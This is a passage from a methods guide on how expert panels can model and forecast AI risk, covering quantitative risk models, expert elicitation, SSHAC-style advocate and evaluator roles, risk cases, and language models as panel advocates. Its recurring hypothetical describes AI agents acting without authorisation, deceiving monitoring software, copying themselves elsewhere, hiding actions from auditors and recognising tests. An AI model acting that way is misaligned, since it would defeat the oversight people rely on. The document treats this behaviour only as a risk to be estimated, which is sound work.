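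Pathways can also overlap. Suppose the payment disruption and the data loss both require companies to give agents full administrative access. If the chance of that is 20%, and each outcome then has a 50% chance of following, each pathway still comes to 10%, but the chance of at least one is now 20% × 75%, or 15%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) handles this by calculating shared steps once instead of combining the totals for whole pathways.

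Their method also allows for an attacker who must choose between routes. A thief who gets data out through an insider with a USB stick won't also send it over the network, because that would double the risk of exposure. The total is again a weighted average, as it is for rival models, but here the weights describe how often thieves pick each route, which someone could in principle count. The weights on rival models describe the panel's uncertainty about which one is true, and good enough evidence would move all the weight to one of them.

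### Tying the steps to evidence

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, published their six-step method in December 2025 to replace guesses with estimates that people can update as AI improves. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks that use language models.

They begin by choosing scenarios. In their example, combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities. They discard the implausible ones and favour those that have been common in the past or that AI would make much easier. They then break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. With invented numbers, 100 gangs making 10 attempts each a year, with a 2% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, would do $20 million of damage a year.

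In the third step, they estimate what all these quantities would be without AI, mostly from historical records, and ask specialists to review the estimates. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The result suggests that reviewers can catch false estimates, but it doesn't show much about whether the other nine were right, and the test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of data.

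The fourth step is to pick indicators of what AI systems can do, which in practice are benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Murray and colleagues accept a benchmark only if researchers take it seriously, its tasks resemble the step being modelled and the best systems still score well below the maximum. The fifth step links the benchmark to the model. Experts imagine that a given task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. They estimate the probability that, say, a criminal gang with full access to that system could write the malicious software it needs. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, using the IDEA protocol to discuss and revise their answers. The estimates form a curve, so when a new system comes out, anyone can look up its benchmark score and read off a new probability for the step.

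Finally, a computer combines the estimates by drawing values many thousands of times from the ranges the experts gave. In each draw, it takes every value from the same expert. This matters for the two panel members who both put a power grid disaster at 9%, one with 90% for the first step and 10% for the second, and the other with the reverse. Keeping each expert's numbers together gives 9%, while averaging each step separately would give 50% × 50%, or 25%, a forecast that neither of them holds.

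A panel is unlikely to do all this for every model. Murray and colleagues say a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. It makes sense to do it only for the steps on which the rival models differ most. In the invented example, that means starting with whether safeguards stop an agent.

The method also fits that example less well than it fits cybercrime. There are no gangs to count, so the panel would have to estimate how many agents are at work and how often one acts without permission. There is also no baseline level of risk without AI, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Benchmarks mostly measure what a system can do, but the panel also needs to know what it tends to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats both as necessary for assessing loss of control, and describes such assessment as closer to prediction than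 to an empirical science. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives no likelihoods for its scenarios.

A score based on how AI systems behave could replace a capability benchmark. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) compares such a score with failure rates in simulated scenarios, because waiting for real failures would be unsafe. Even if the two matched closely, the panel would still have to judge how often the simulated failures would happen in ordinary use.

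### Obstacles that a panel inherits

Jackson and colleagues published their list of unsolved problems in September 2026, basing it partly on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray is one of the main contributors, so the list is largely the field's own account of its difficulties.

Much of the trouble is with data. The participants thought that benchmarks show whether a capability exists but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. They also worried that AI systems may notice when someone is testing them. This matters for the invented panel because the evidence would be most misleading if the evasion model is right. Records of past incidents are also incomplete and often don't show what part AI played. As AI becomes a normal tool for attackers, it will get harder to find out what attacks would look like without it.

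Another problem is that the probabilities in a model tend to rise and fall together. Suppose there is an even chance that agents turn out to be highly capable. If they do, each of three steps has a 50% chance, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 30% chance on average, and multiplying the three averages gives a 2.7% chance that all three happen. The right answer is the average of 12.5% and 0.1%, or 6.3%. Members avoid this error if they estimate each step assuming the previous ones have happened, but this is hard to keep in mind. Modelling the connections explicitly soon becomes unmanageable, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten quantities form 45.

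Many participants doubted that more detail was worth having when the data were so poor. Assigned advocates can also use detail to cheat. Seven steps that each sound 90% likely have a combined probability of only 48%, so an advocate who wants a low number can keep adding steps, while one who wants a high number can add alternative routes. Some of Murray and colleagues' rules help. They leave out any step that the harm doesn't strictly require, and any step that could fail only for a reason already counted. They stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate it, and don't split it at all if there are good data on how often it happens but none on how it happens. Requiring rival models to use the same steps wherever possible would make padding easier to spot.

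Models also go out of date because attackers and defenders adapt, so a chain of events that is plausible in 2026 may no longer be plausible by 2029. They are also hard to check, since the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For instance, an experiment could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and the modellers could compare the result with the probability they had given for that step.

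Jackson and colleagues' most useful conclusion for a convener is that the field should expect to keep several models and compare them. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, confidence in those answers should rise. If the answers diverge, comparing the models shows which assumptions matter. Models may also agree on which countermeasure would help most while disagreeing about the size of the risk. These are good reasons to prepare rival models for a panel, but the paper's comparison with weather forecasting makes the models seem easier to test than they are. Forecasters can check their models against tomorrow's weather, while a panel has no comparable way to judge how much to trust the evasion model. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when their builders relied on the same few benchmarks.

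### Drawing a model out of an expert

Many experts on AI risk hold firm views without having a model. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to identify the beliefs behind such a view in about an hour. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with someone's forecast of a distant event and shows how nearer events would change that forecast.

They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewee then suggested events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would greatly raise this probability. If the probability was already very high, the interviewer might ask for events that would lower it. The interviewee chose the best suggestion, made it more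 specific, and estimated the probability of extinction if that event happened. The two then repeated these steps for two later dates.

The interviewers regretted not asking how likely each event was, and a convener should ask. In an invented example, a member puts the chance of $1 billion of damage at 10%. She gives a 20% chance that auditors will find agents hiding their actions by 2028, and says this discovery would raise her forecast to 30%. Her forecast if they find nothing must then be 5%, because 20% of 30% plus 80% of 5% is 10%. If she had said the discovery would raise it to 60%, her answers would contradict each other, because 20% of 60% is 12%, which already exceeds her overall forecast of 10%. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often made this kind of mistake at first.

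The interviewers and several colleagues turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions precise enough to settle later. "AI takes away people's basic rights" is too vague to settle, so their version covers, among other things, whether by 2030 AI systems in some country will keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of their questions with 10 popular ones from forecasting websites. Seven or eight superforecasters rated each question by how much they expected its answer to change their forecast of extinction. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

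The comparison was not quite fair. Most of the interview questions had already passed a screening for informativeness in which the same superforecasters took part, while the researchers had chosen the website questions for their popularity. A few high ratings also raised the averages considerably. The ninefold difference is also between small numbers, since even the best question for 2030 would remove, on average, less than 4% of a rater's uncertainty about extinction. The study is decent evidence that interviews produce questions that forecasters consider relevant. Nobody yet knows whether the forecasters would change their minds as they predicted, because the first of these questions don't resolve until 2030.

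Before giving an advocate a conditional tree, a convener must also have someone ask the expert why the event would change the forecast. A risk model needs an account of how the harm comes about, and McCaslin and colleagues did not require the events in their trees to cause extinction or even contribute to it. The concerned experts in the study thought extinction would be about 1.9 times as likely if AI systems had shut many people out of elections, bank accounts or jobs by 2030. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Will Aldred pointed out that such a shock might also make governments take the danger seriously and so reduce it. An advocate arguing that safeguards will work and one arguing that they will fail could both cite this event in their briefs and draw opposite conclusions from it.

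### Choosing the set

The choice of models can determine the result before anyone speaks. Suppose the invented panel has no idea which of its three models is right and weights them equally, which gives an average of 17%. The convener could change that average without any new evidence, while still weighting the models equally. Splitting the evasion model in two, so that one advocate argues that agents will deceive the monitoring software and another that they will copy themselves elsewhere, raises the average to about 23%. Splitting only the model in which safeguards keep pace lowers it to 13%, and dropping evasion from the original three as too speculative lowers it to 5.5%.

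Even if a panel rejects equal weights, presenting two versions of a model separately can give that model too much weight. People tend to spread their probability over whatever options they see, which psychologists call partition dependence, and a model with two advocates also gets twice the speaking time. Two versions should have separate advocates only if they predict different observations or give clearly different chances of the harm. Otherwise, one advocate can present both.

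Organisers also miss models because of whom they ask. McCaslin and colleagues wanted a range of opinion, but they found their experts through their funders' recommendations and their own networks. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%, so the team added the three superforecasters. A convener who drew models only from those experts would risk the one-sidedness of the Team B exercise. For the question about agents, it would help to ask people who run payment systems or handle computer break-ins, because they may know of safeguards or weaknesses that AI researchers have never heard of.

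Choosing scenarios by looking at the past leaves some out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours kinds of attack that have been common before. They defend this for forecasts covering the next 12 months, but the defence is weaker for a question that runs to the end of 2030. They also make no allowance for routes to harm that nobody has modelled, although their mathematics could include one. The workshop participants accordingly thought that many current estimates are best read as lower bounds. That holds for additive models, where every missing pathway would add to the total. When the models are rival accounts, however, including a missing one could raise or lower the estimate, depending on whether it is more or less alarming than the others.

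The wording of the question can exclude a danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes loss of control that involves many AI systems or that results from people passively handing over control. If thousands of trading agents each made only trades that their owners allowed and together caused a market crash, the loss might far exceed $1 billion. The crash would still not count in the invented example, because no agent did anything unauthorised. If the assessment's readers care about that kind of loss, the panel needs a second question.

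Before assigning positions, the convener can ask each member to write a one-page model privately. The convener then combines the models that make the same predictions and sends the proposed set back to the members, who each privately state the probability that none of the models is right. If several of them answer 30%, the set is missing something they know about, and identifying it takes much less work before anyone has written a brief.

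## Assigning the roles and running the exchange

Once a panel has its set of risk models, the convener must decide who will argue for them and who will judge the arguments. Earthquake scientists have long divided work this way. In the 1980s, the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory each used experts to estimate how hard the ground might shake at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their estimates for the same plants differed, which mattered because engineers use such figures to decide how much shaking a plant must withstand.

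The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other sponsors asked a committee of seven, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), to work out how to run these studies. The work took four years. The committee's main conclusion, given in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), was that hazard studies differed for procedural rather than technical reasons. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) explains that the two organisations had questioned their experts and combined the answers in different ways.

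The committee did not fully show how it reached this conclusion. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed its work and asked it to document what it had learned from earlier studies. According to the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, the final report still lacked those details. By March 1995, when the National Academies reviewers sent the committee's sponsors a letter about the draft, the NRC had also blamed the way experts were consulted. The conclusion is plausible, but one of the sponsors already believed it.

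### Who argues and who judges

The committee defined the roles of proponent, evaluator and integrator. Proponents must answer challenges to the positions they argue for, and the integrator takes intellectual responsibility for the joint result. The same people usually evaluate and integrate, but proponents have no say in how much weight each model gets. Resource experts explain a dataset or a method without recommending a conclusion.

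The panel estimating the chance of $1 billion of damage from unauthorised action by an AI agent could use the same division of roles. A proponent would argue that agents will evade safeguards. A resource expert would explain how auditors checked the agents' logs and what they could have missed. The evaluators would question both, and the integrator would turn the evaluators' conclusions into a probability.

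Good evaluators are harder to find than good proponents. Hanks and colleagues observe that some earth scientists have built their reputations on "I am right, and you are wrong". Such people do well as proponents but often fail as evaluators. Other experts know surprisingly little about any model except their own. NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* makes the leader of the evaluating team responsible for removing a member who repeatedly takes sides and will not stop.

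The National Academies reviewers approved of the separate roles. They were less sure about also requiring evaluators to judge what the whole informed scientific community thinks, in addition to what they think themselves.

### Three workshops

The most commonly used full version has three workshops. The first covers the questions that matter most to the result and the data that could answer them. Analysts show some early calculations there. The NRC suggests dividing the figures by a reference value so that participants see which choices matter without becoming attached to a particular answer.

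An AI panel could do something similar with its models. The evasion model gives a risk 40 times as high as the model in which safeguards keep pace, because the two differ by a factor of 2 on how likely agents are to try anything serious, 8 on how likely safeguards are to fail, and 2.5 on how often the damage reaches $1 billion. Showing only these ratios would direct attention to the safeguards without anchoring anyone on 1% or 40%.

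At the second workshop, proponents of rival models debate them, and the evaluators challenge their arguments. The evaluators then build a preliminary model of their own in smaller meetings. At the third workshop, they have to defend it. Independent reviewers who have followed the study from the start question them about it, while the analysts show which of the evaluators' choices affect the result most.

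Between workshops, the evaluators avoid writing up the preliminary model in detail. The NRC warns that people who have put weeks into a draft become reluctant to change it. A convener is most likely to leave out the third workshop, since the debate is over by then. But without it, the panel cross-examines only its advocates and never tests the assumptions of the people who decide the result.

### Four levels of effort

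Budnitz and colleagues defined four levels of study. Sponsors choose a level based on how complex and disputed the question is, how much it affects the result, and how much money and time they have. The staffing in this table follows the NRC's 2018 guidelines.

| Level | How the evaluators learn about rival models | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They read the literature | A small team and at least two reviewers |
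| 2 | They also contact proponents and resource experts individually | A small team and at least two reviewers |
| 3 | They bring the experts together in workshops | A team of five or more and ideally five reviewers |
| 4 | They attend workshops, but several evaluators or teams each build their own model | As level 3, with a facilitator who combines the results |

Studies at the upper levels are slow. A level 4 earthquake study for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, took 25 experts four years. Another, for four Swiss power stations, also took four years, with 21 experts. A level 3 study can take as long. The Electric Power Research Institute chose that level for a study it finished in 2004, partly to avoid the cost of level 4, but the study still took a core team of three four years.

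The *Glossary of Key Terms* from a later update of that study describes a process closer to what an AI panel could manage. The organisers used an enhanced version of level 2, with five working meetings (one by conference call) and a one-day workshop.

Users have disagreed about what level 4 adds. Hanks and colleagues thought that several evaluators working in parallel gave more confidence in the result, because using one team doesn't show whether another would have reached the same answer. By 2018, the NRC considered levels 3 and 4 equally reassuring to a regulator. When Hanks and colleagues looked in 2009, nobody had settled the matter by repeating a whole study with different experts.

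No one can show that the SSHAC process makes estimates more accurate. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove a study has represented the uncertainty properly, and the earthquakes that matter most to a nuclear plant are too rare to check estimates against. SSHAC does offer more than twenty years of practical experience, in countries including Switzerland, South Africa and Japan. The National Academies reviewers thought the full procedure too expensive for anything but major critical facilities, and recommended simpler methods for the rest.

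### Four ways to assign positions

SSHAC proponents normally believe what they argue. Hanks and colleagues expect each proponent to advocate a single model, generally one they developed. In its *Southwestern U.S. Ground Motion Characterization Project Plan* (2014), written for a level 3 study of nuclear plants in California and Arizona, GeoPentech likewise expected most proponents to be people who had built the models. The plan allowed for views ranging from mainstream to extreme.

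The NRC's 2018 guidelines go slightly further by allowing a proponent to present another researcher's model. They also allow an evaluator to become a proponent for part of a workshop, as long as everyone knows about the switch and the evaluator returns to being impartial afterwards. The NRC found the switch useful because people who made it were willing to reveal weaknesses in their own models, and some even proposed that the study should not adopt them. But no SSHAC study appears to have asked evaluators to argue for models they rejected, so the process is a precedent for separating advocates from judges, not for assigning advocates positions they do not hold.

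A convener who does want to assign positions can do it in four ways.

| Assignment | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| By the member's own view | The advocate knows the evidence and means what they say | Models that nobody holds go undefended, and conceding a point may cost the advocate face |
| Against the member's own view | The advocate has to study a case they had dismissed | The advocate may write a feeble brief, deliberately or not |
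| At random | The assignment reveals nothing about belief, and organisers can measure what the role does to forecasts | The person who knows a model best may have to argue for another |
| By rotation | Everyone sees each model from the inside and has less time to become attached to one | It takes much longer, and each attempt may be shallow |

If members are assigned against their own views and there are only two models, anyone who knows the rule can work out what each advocate really thinks. A random draw conceals their views but wastes expertise. If three advocates each favour a different one of three models, a draw gives all of them their preferred model one time in six and none of them their preferred model one time in three.

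Rotation helped the Munich students mention more facts but did not help them choose better, and it takes longer. Three advocates who each speak for ten minutes on each of three models take 90 minutes instead of 30.

No experiment has compared all four methods on a forecasting panel, so the choice is a matter of judgement. Sincere dissenters tend to be more effective than appointed ones, so members who believe a model can argue for it as their own view, and the convener can draw lots to find advocates for the remaining models. Suppose one of the six panel members believes the first model of agent safeguards, another believes the second, and nobody believes the evasion model. One of the other four draws the evasion model, and the remaining three become evaluators.

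Evaluators should know which advocates believe the position they are arguing. This would be hard to hide among experts who have published their opinions, and evaluators who found out halfway through might trust the process less. But a convener who wants to measure how roles change forecasts has to assign every position at random, because people who argue their own views already differed from the others before the exchange.

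### The exchange in order

The following procedure borrows the separation of roles from SSHAC and fits it into one meeting. Nobody has tested this particular sequence.

1. Before anyone knows their role, every member records a private forecast. The convener then gives everyone the same file of evidence and announces the assignments.
2. Each advocate writes a brief of up to four pages under the same headings as the others. It gives the steps of the model and their probabilities, the best evidence for them, what people should observe if the model is right, and the weakest point in the case. If the advocate drew the model by lot, someone outside the panel who really holds it reads the brief and points out what is missing.
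3. The evaluators read all the briefs and send at least one written question to each advocate. The advocates reply in writing, which leaves more of the meeting for questions that a short answer cannot settle.
4. At the meeting, the advocates speak for ten minutes each, in an order decided by lot. The evaluators then question each of them for 20 minutes, while the other advocates listen.
5. Each advocate has ten minutes for rebuttal and must name the step under attack. The evasion advocate could not simply call the others complacent. She could say that the 10% chance of safeguards failing relies on tests that agents may be able to recognise.
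6. Each advocate explains one rival's case, and the rival says whether the account is fair. If it is not, the advocate tries again. With three advocates, each can restate the case of the person who spoke after them, and the last restates the first.
7. The convener tells the advocates that their roles are over. Everyone records a second private forecast, and only then do the former advocates say, in their own names, which parts of their briefs they believe.

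The evaluators ask their questions before the rebuttals because advocates tend to attack whatever is easiest, which may have little effect on the forecast. Restatement could reasonably come earlier. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport recommended that people describe an opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction before criticising it, which prevents a debate about something nobody claimed. Restatement after the rebuttals shows whether the advocates understood the replies, and it makes them think about another model just before they leave their roles. A panel with a spare hour could include restatement both before and after the rebuttals.

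Advocates have to be explicitly released from their role, or one may keep defending the evasion model because they think the job is unfinished. Recording the second forecast before the advocates give their own views keeps those views from influencing the other participants' forecasts.

After the release, the evaluators discuss the models among themselves and the integrator drafts a joint result. On another day, the outside reviewers question them about it, as in SSHAC's third workshop.

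### How long and how many

Each model takes 50 minutes of the meeting: 10 for the opening, 20 for questions, 10 for rebuttal and 10 for restatement. With 15 minutes for the release, three models need two and three-quarter hours, and five need almost four and a half. A panel with more than five models should probably merge some or add a second day, because evaluators are unlikely to question the seventh advocate as carefully as the first.

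Participants spend most of their time preparing for the meeting. If each advocate prepares for two days and each evaluator for one, and the meeting takes everyone half a day, a panel of three advocates and three evaluators spends 12 working days in total before anyone drafts the assessment.

| Choice | Suggestion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates | One for each model | Judgement, in line with SSHAC practice |
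| Evaluators | At least three, none of them advocates | Judgement (the NRC asks for teams of five or more at level 3) |
| Outside reviewers | Two | NRC's minimum for its simplest studies |
| Practice | One unimportant question beforehand | Weak evidence from the Munich experiment |
| Meeting | 50 minutes for each model | Judgement |
| Preparation | Two days for an advocate and one for an evaluator | Judgement |

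The NRC based its numbers on experience, not on comparisons of panels of different sizes. Three evaluators is a compromise between one, whose opinions would entirely determine the result, and five, which would almost double the number of uncommitted experts the convener has to find. Anyone planning a larger study should allow for delays. A level 3 study of earthquake sources across the central and eastern United States was due to finish in September 2010, after two years, but its report is dated 2012.

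### Safety cases and risk cases

Some assessments lead to a decision about whether to release a particular AI system. In these assessments, the developer might present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies already write safety cases for aircraft, railways and oil platforms.

A weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them look for reasons to think the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. He recommended renaming such documents "risk cases" to encourage a different attitude.

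*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the people judging a safety case for advanced AI also consider a risk case, which argues that the danger is unacceptable. The developer then has an opponent whose job is to find what the safety case leaves out.

This is close to assigned advocacy, but the two sides have unequal tasks. Suppose a regulator will approve an AI agent only if the chance of $1 billion of damage is below 2%. The developer argues that safeguards will keep pace, which gives a 1% chance. The author of the risk case presents an evasion model, which gives 40%. If the regulator puts a 97% chance on the developer's model and 3% on the evasion model, the overall risk is 0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 40%, or about 2.2%, and the application fails. The author of the risk case can win without making evasion seem at all likely. That may be right when the harm is severe,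 but the regulator's decision then reveals little about which model it thought correct.

A forecasting panel also usually needs more than two sides. The author of a risk case can combine every route to harm in one document, but a panel that must publish a probability has to know how much each route contributes. The developer also starts with large advantages, including more staff and better access to the system. An opponent who cannot run tests on the system may end up criticising the wording of the safety case.

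No developer or regulator appears to have published a complete risk case in response to an AI safety case in 2025 or 2026. The nearest example is probably METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, which assessed the risk that the company's models would sabotage people's work. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. An outside review can expose a bad argument, but the reviewer does not have to make the best case for the opposite conclusion, so it is closer to devil's advocacy than to a risk case.

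### How the exchange goes wrong

Some failures are visible while the exchange is still going on, when the convener can do something about them.

| Failure | Signs | What the convener can do |
|---|---|---|
| Token opposition | The brief cites nothing that its rivals had not already cited, and its author concedes every hard question | Replace the advocate or allow more time to prepare |
| Straw-man brief | Someone who really holds the model does not recognise it | Have that person correct the brief before the evaluators read it |
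| Unequal skill | Evaluators praise one speaker but cannot say which step of the model they changed their minds about | Ask for reasons step by step, and give the weaker advocate a partner |
| Unequal time or access | One advocate overruns, or only one has seen the test data | Keep to the clock and share the data with everyone |
| Advocates holding the pen | The draft describes one model in its advocate's words and the others in summary | Give the drafting to someone who did not argue |
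| A role that never ends | A former advocate still says "our side" after the release | Repeat the release and keep that person out of the weighting |

Differences in the advocates' skill can distort a forecast without anyone noticing. Suppose the evaluators first weight three models of agent safeguards equally, which produces a risk of 17%. The evasion advocate is by far the best speaker, and after the exchange they give her model half of the weight and the others a quarter each. The risk rises to almost 23%, even though the evaluators had already read all the evidence she presented. SSHAC's guidelines address this partly by requiring evaluators to justify their weights in writing to the reviewers, who can question a stated reason more easily than an impression.

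An advocate assigned an unfamiliar model may unintentionally present a straw man because they don't know its best arguments. Evaluators who don't know those arguments either will conclude that the model is weak. This is worse than leaving the model out, because the panel can then claim to have considered it. Checking the case with someone outside the panel who believes the model takes perhaps an hour and is probably the easiest safeguard in the procedure.

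Advocates can also gain control over the result gradually. In the Electric Power Research Institute's 2004 study, the core team held several workshops where it presented its own models to the proponents for review. Hanks and colleagues report that the project drifted into an uncertain position between levels 3 and 4. The team had good reason to consult the proponents, who knew their own models best. A panel can keep that benefit by letting former advocates correct the draft's description of their own model, but not the weight it receives or the descriptions of other models.

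## Using language models as advocates

When nobody on a panel believes that AI agents will evade safeguards, the convener has to draw lots to choose someone to argue that they will. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could write the argument instead. A panel might also use one to pass on doubts that members don't want to voice openly, or to simulate extra experts. Nobody appears to have tried an AI advocate on an AI risk panel, so the evidence comes from chat experiments with volunteers, simulated expert surveys and debates about questions with known answers.

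### Arguing for what nobody believes

In the six-member panel with three evaluators, assigning the evasion model to an AI advocate would free one member to serve as a fourth evaluator. That member would also avoid spending days on a case that might change their beliefs. The main worry is that the evaluators will not take the AI's arguments seriously.

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested a language-model devil's advocate with 48 people in Korea, in 12 groups of four. Each group had three "seniors", who could award a bonus to the one "junior". In an online chat, the groups discussed which employee to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards the safe option and the junior towards a bolder one. In one of the two discussions, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the prevailing view about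 every eight messages.

| Average rating out of 7 | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | 5.10 | 5.55 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | 5.31 | 5.89 |
| Feeling safe to speak | 5.38 | 5.65 (not significant) |
| Workload | 3.93 | 4.12 (not significant) |

The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the AI improved the decisions. Satisfaction is a poor substitute, since the happier groups in the 1986 experiment with business cases did worse work. One senior said the AI was useful at first as a trigger, but that he tended to ignore it as the discussion went on.

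An experiment by Chiang and colleagues came closer to measuring the quality of decisions. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, reports that in this experiment an AI devil's advocate that challenged the majority's opinion did little to help groups use AI advice appropriately. Neither experiment tested a full brief for a rival risk model, which would give evaluators more material than an objection every eight messages.

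### Passing on a doubt anonymously

*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee and Kim, 2025) proposes another use for the same system. A member who disagrees with the majority sends the AI a private message, which the AI rewords and posts as its own opinion.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in 24 groups. Half the groups had the ordinary AI devil's advocate, and half had one that also relayed the junior's messages. Only the juniors knew about this private channel. The results for the ordinary version match those of the 2025 paper, so the two papers probably describe some of the same groups.

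Juniors who had the channel felt less safe speaking up, rating their safety at 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 for juniors in discussions without AI. They typed somewhat more but felt more marginalised. In interviews, seniors admitted ignoring the messages because they came from an AI. This may explain the result, since the juniors watched the group dismiss their ideas. Only 12 juniors used the channel, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

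An expert panel has a further reason not to present a member's dissent as a chatbot's. An engineer's sincere belief that AI will bring down a power grid is evidence, and the evaluators lose that evidence if they think a chatbot produced the argument. Hiding the source would also break the traceable account. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) argues that designers must treat anonymity and authenticity as separate aims. A panel could get some of both by using a language model to disguise the engineer's writing style and labelling the message as a panel member's view. But if she is the only member who knows about power grids, everyone will guess who wrote it.

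### Simulated experts

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced all the people in a Delphi study, including the mediator, with language models. They gave five simulated panelists different professional backgrounds, such as malware analysis or security compliance.

They first tested simulated panels on questions with known answers, using a single round. They showed each panel how well various AI agents had done on a set of hacking tasks, hid one score, and asked the panel to estimate it. Across three such sets, the estimates of panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' scores. The estimates were little better than noise when the names of the agents and tasks were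 removed.

This is impressive, but placing one agent among others with known scores is much easier than forecasting a new kind of harm. On one of the three sets, the largest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel had seen. A forecast of what AI agents will do in 2030 also has to go beyond the known range.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with real ones. In March 2025, Murray's team had published two human panels' estimates of the chance that attackers with AI help would succeed in writing malware. The human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by 5.0 points, so it must have differed from the other by at least 11.6. A convener who cites a simulated panel's agreement with experts as evidence should therefore say which experts it agreed with.

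In a study of ransomware, the simulated panels' estimates were close to those of human experts for probabilities but not for counts, such as the number of attackers. The estimates diverged further on sea levels. Twenty-two human experts had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels under strong warming. Their median for 2050 was 120 millimetres, while the simulated medians were about 65. For 2300, the medians of the two simulated panels differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

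Even close agreement would show only that the simulation reproduces what experts think. Suppose human and simulated panels both put the chance of $1 billion of damage from an unauthorised AI agent at 10%. If both relied on the same few papers and those papers were wrong, the panels would still agree, though the actual risk could be 1% or 40%. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with experts as supporting evidence and acknowledge that none of their tests can provide final proof.

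Simulated panelists also resemble one another too closely. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same language model gave answers that differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after reading a summary of the panel's answers. The same persona on different language models gave answers that differed by 4.8 points and then 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five. If six people averaged 10% and a convener added 20 simulated members who all said 30%, the mean would rise to about 25%, though the panel would have gained little more than one opinion.

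Simulated panels are better used for rehearsal. The ransomware briefing gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment ($550,000). Lorenz and Fritz asked about the payment by victims who do pay, but four of the five panelists in each simulated panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. Clearer wording removed most of the gap between the simulated and human answers. A convener could look for ambiguities like this in an afternoon, before taking up any expert's time.

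### Helping opponents design a test

Language models can also help people who actually disagree. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute between two camps of researchers. People shown a display of faces tend to overestimate the share that belong to a minority. The camps disagreed about whether viewers overestimate it even more when that group is also a minority where the viewers live.

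Language models extracted the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. People overestimated more when the group was a minority in their own community. After the camps saw the results, their levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

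Mellers and colleagues point out that they did not compare their method with adversarial collaboration without AI. The new data may have brought the camps together, and the AI may only have saved them some work. They also suggest that an AI tool can serve as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. People who disagree about the dangers of AI may not accept an AI company's product as neutral, even if psychologists arguing about faces might.

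### Two AI debaters and a judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

Early studies of debate between language models had mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the relevant text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer directly. An AI risk panel is closer to the second case, since everyone receives the same file of evidence.

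In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning two GPT-4o debaters. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, who argued for the right answer about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

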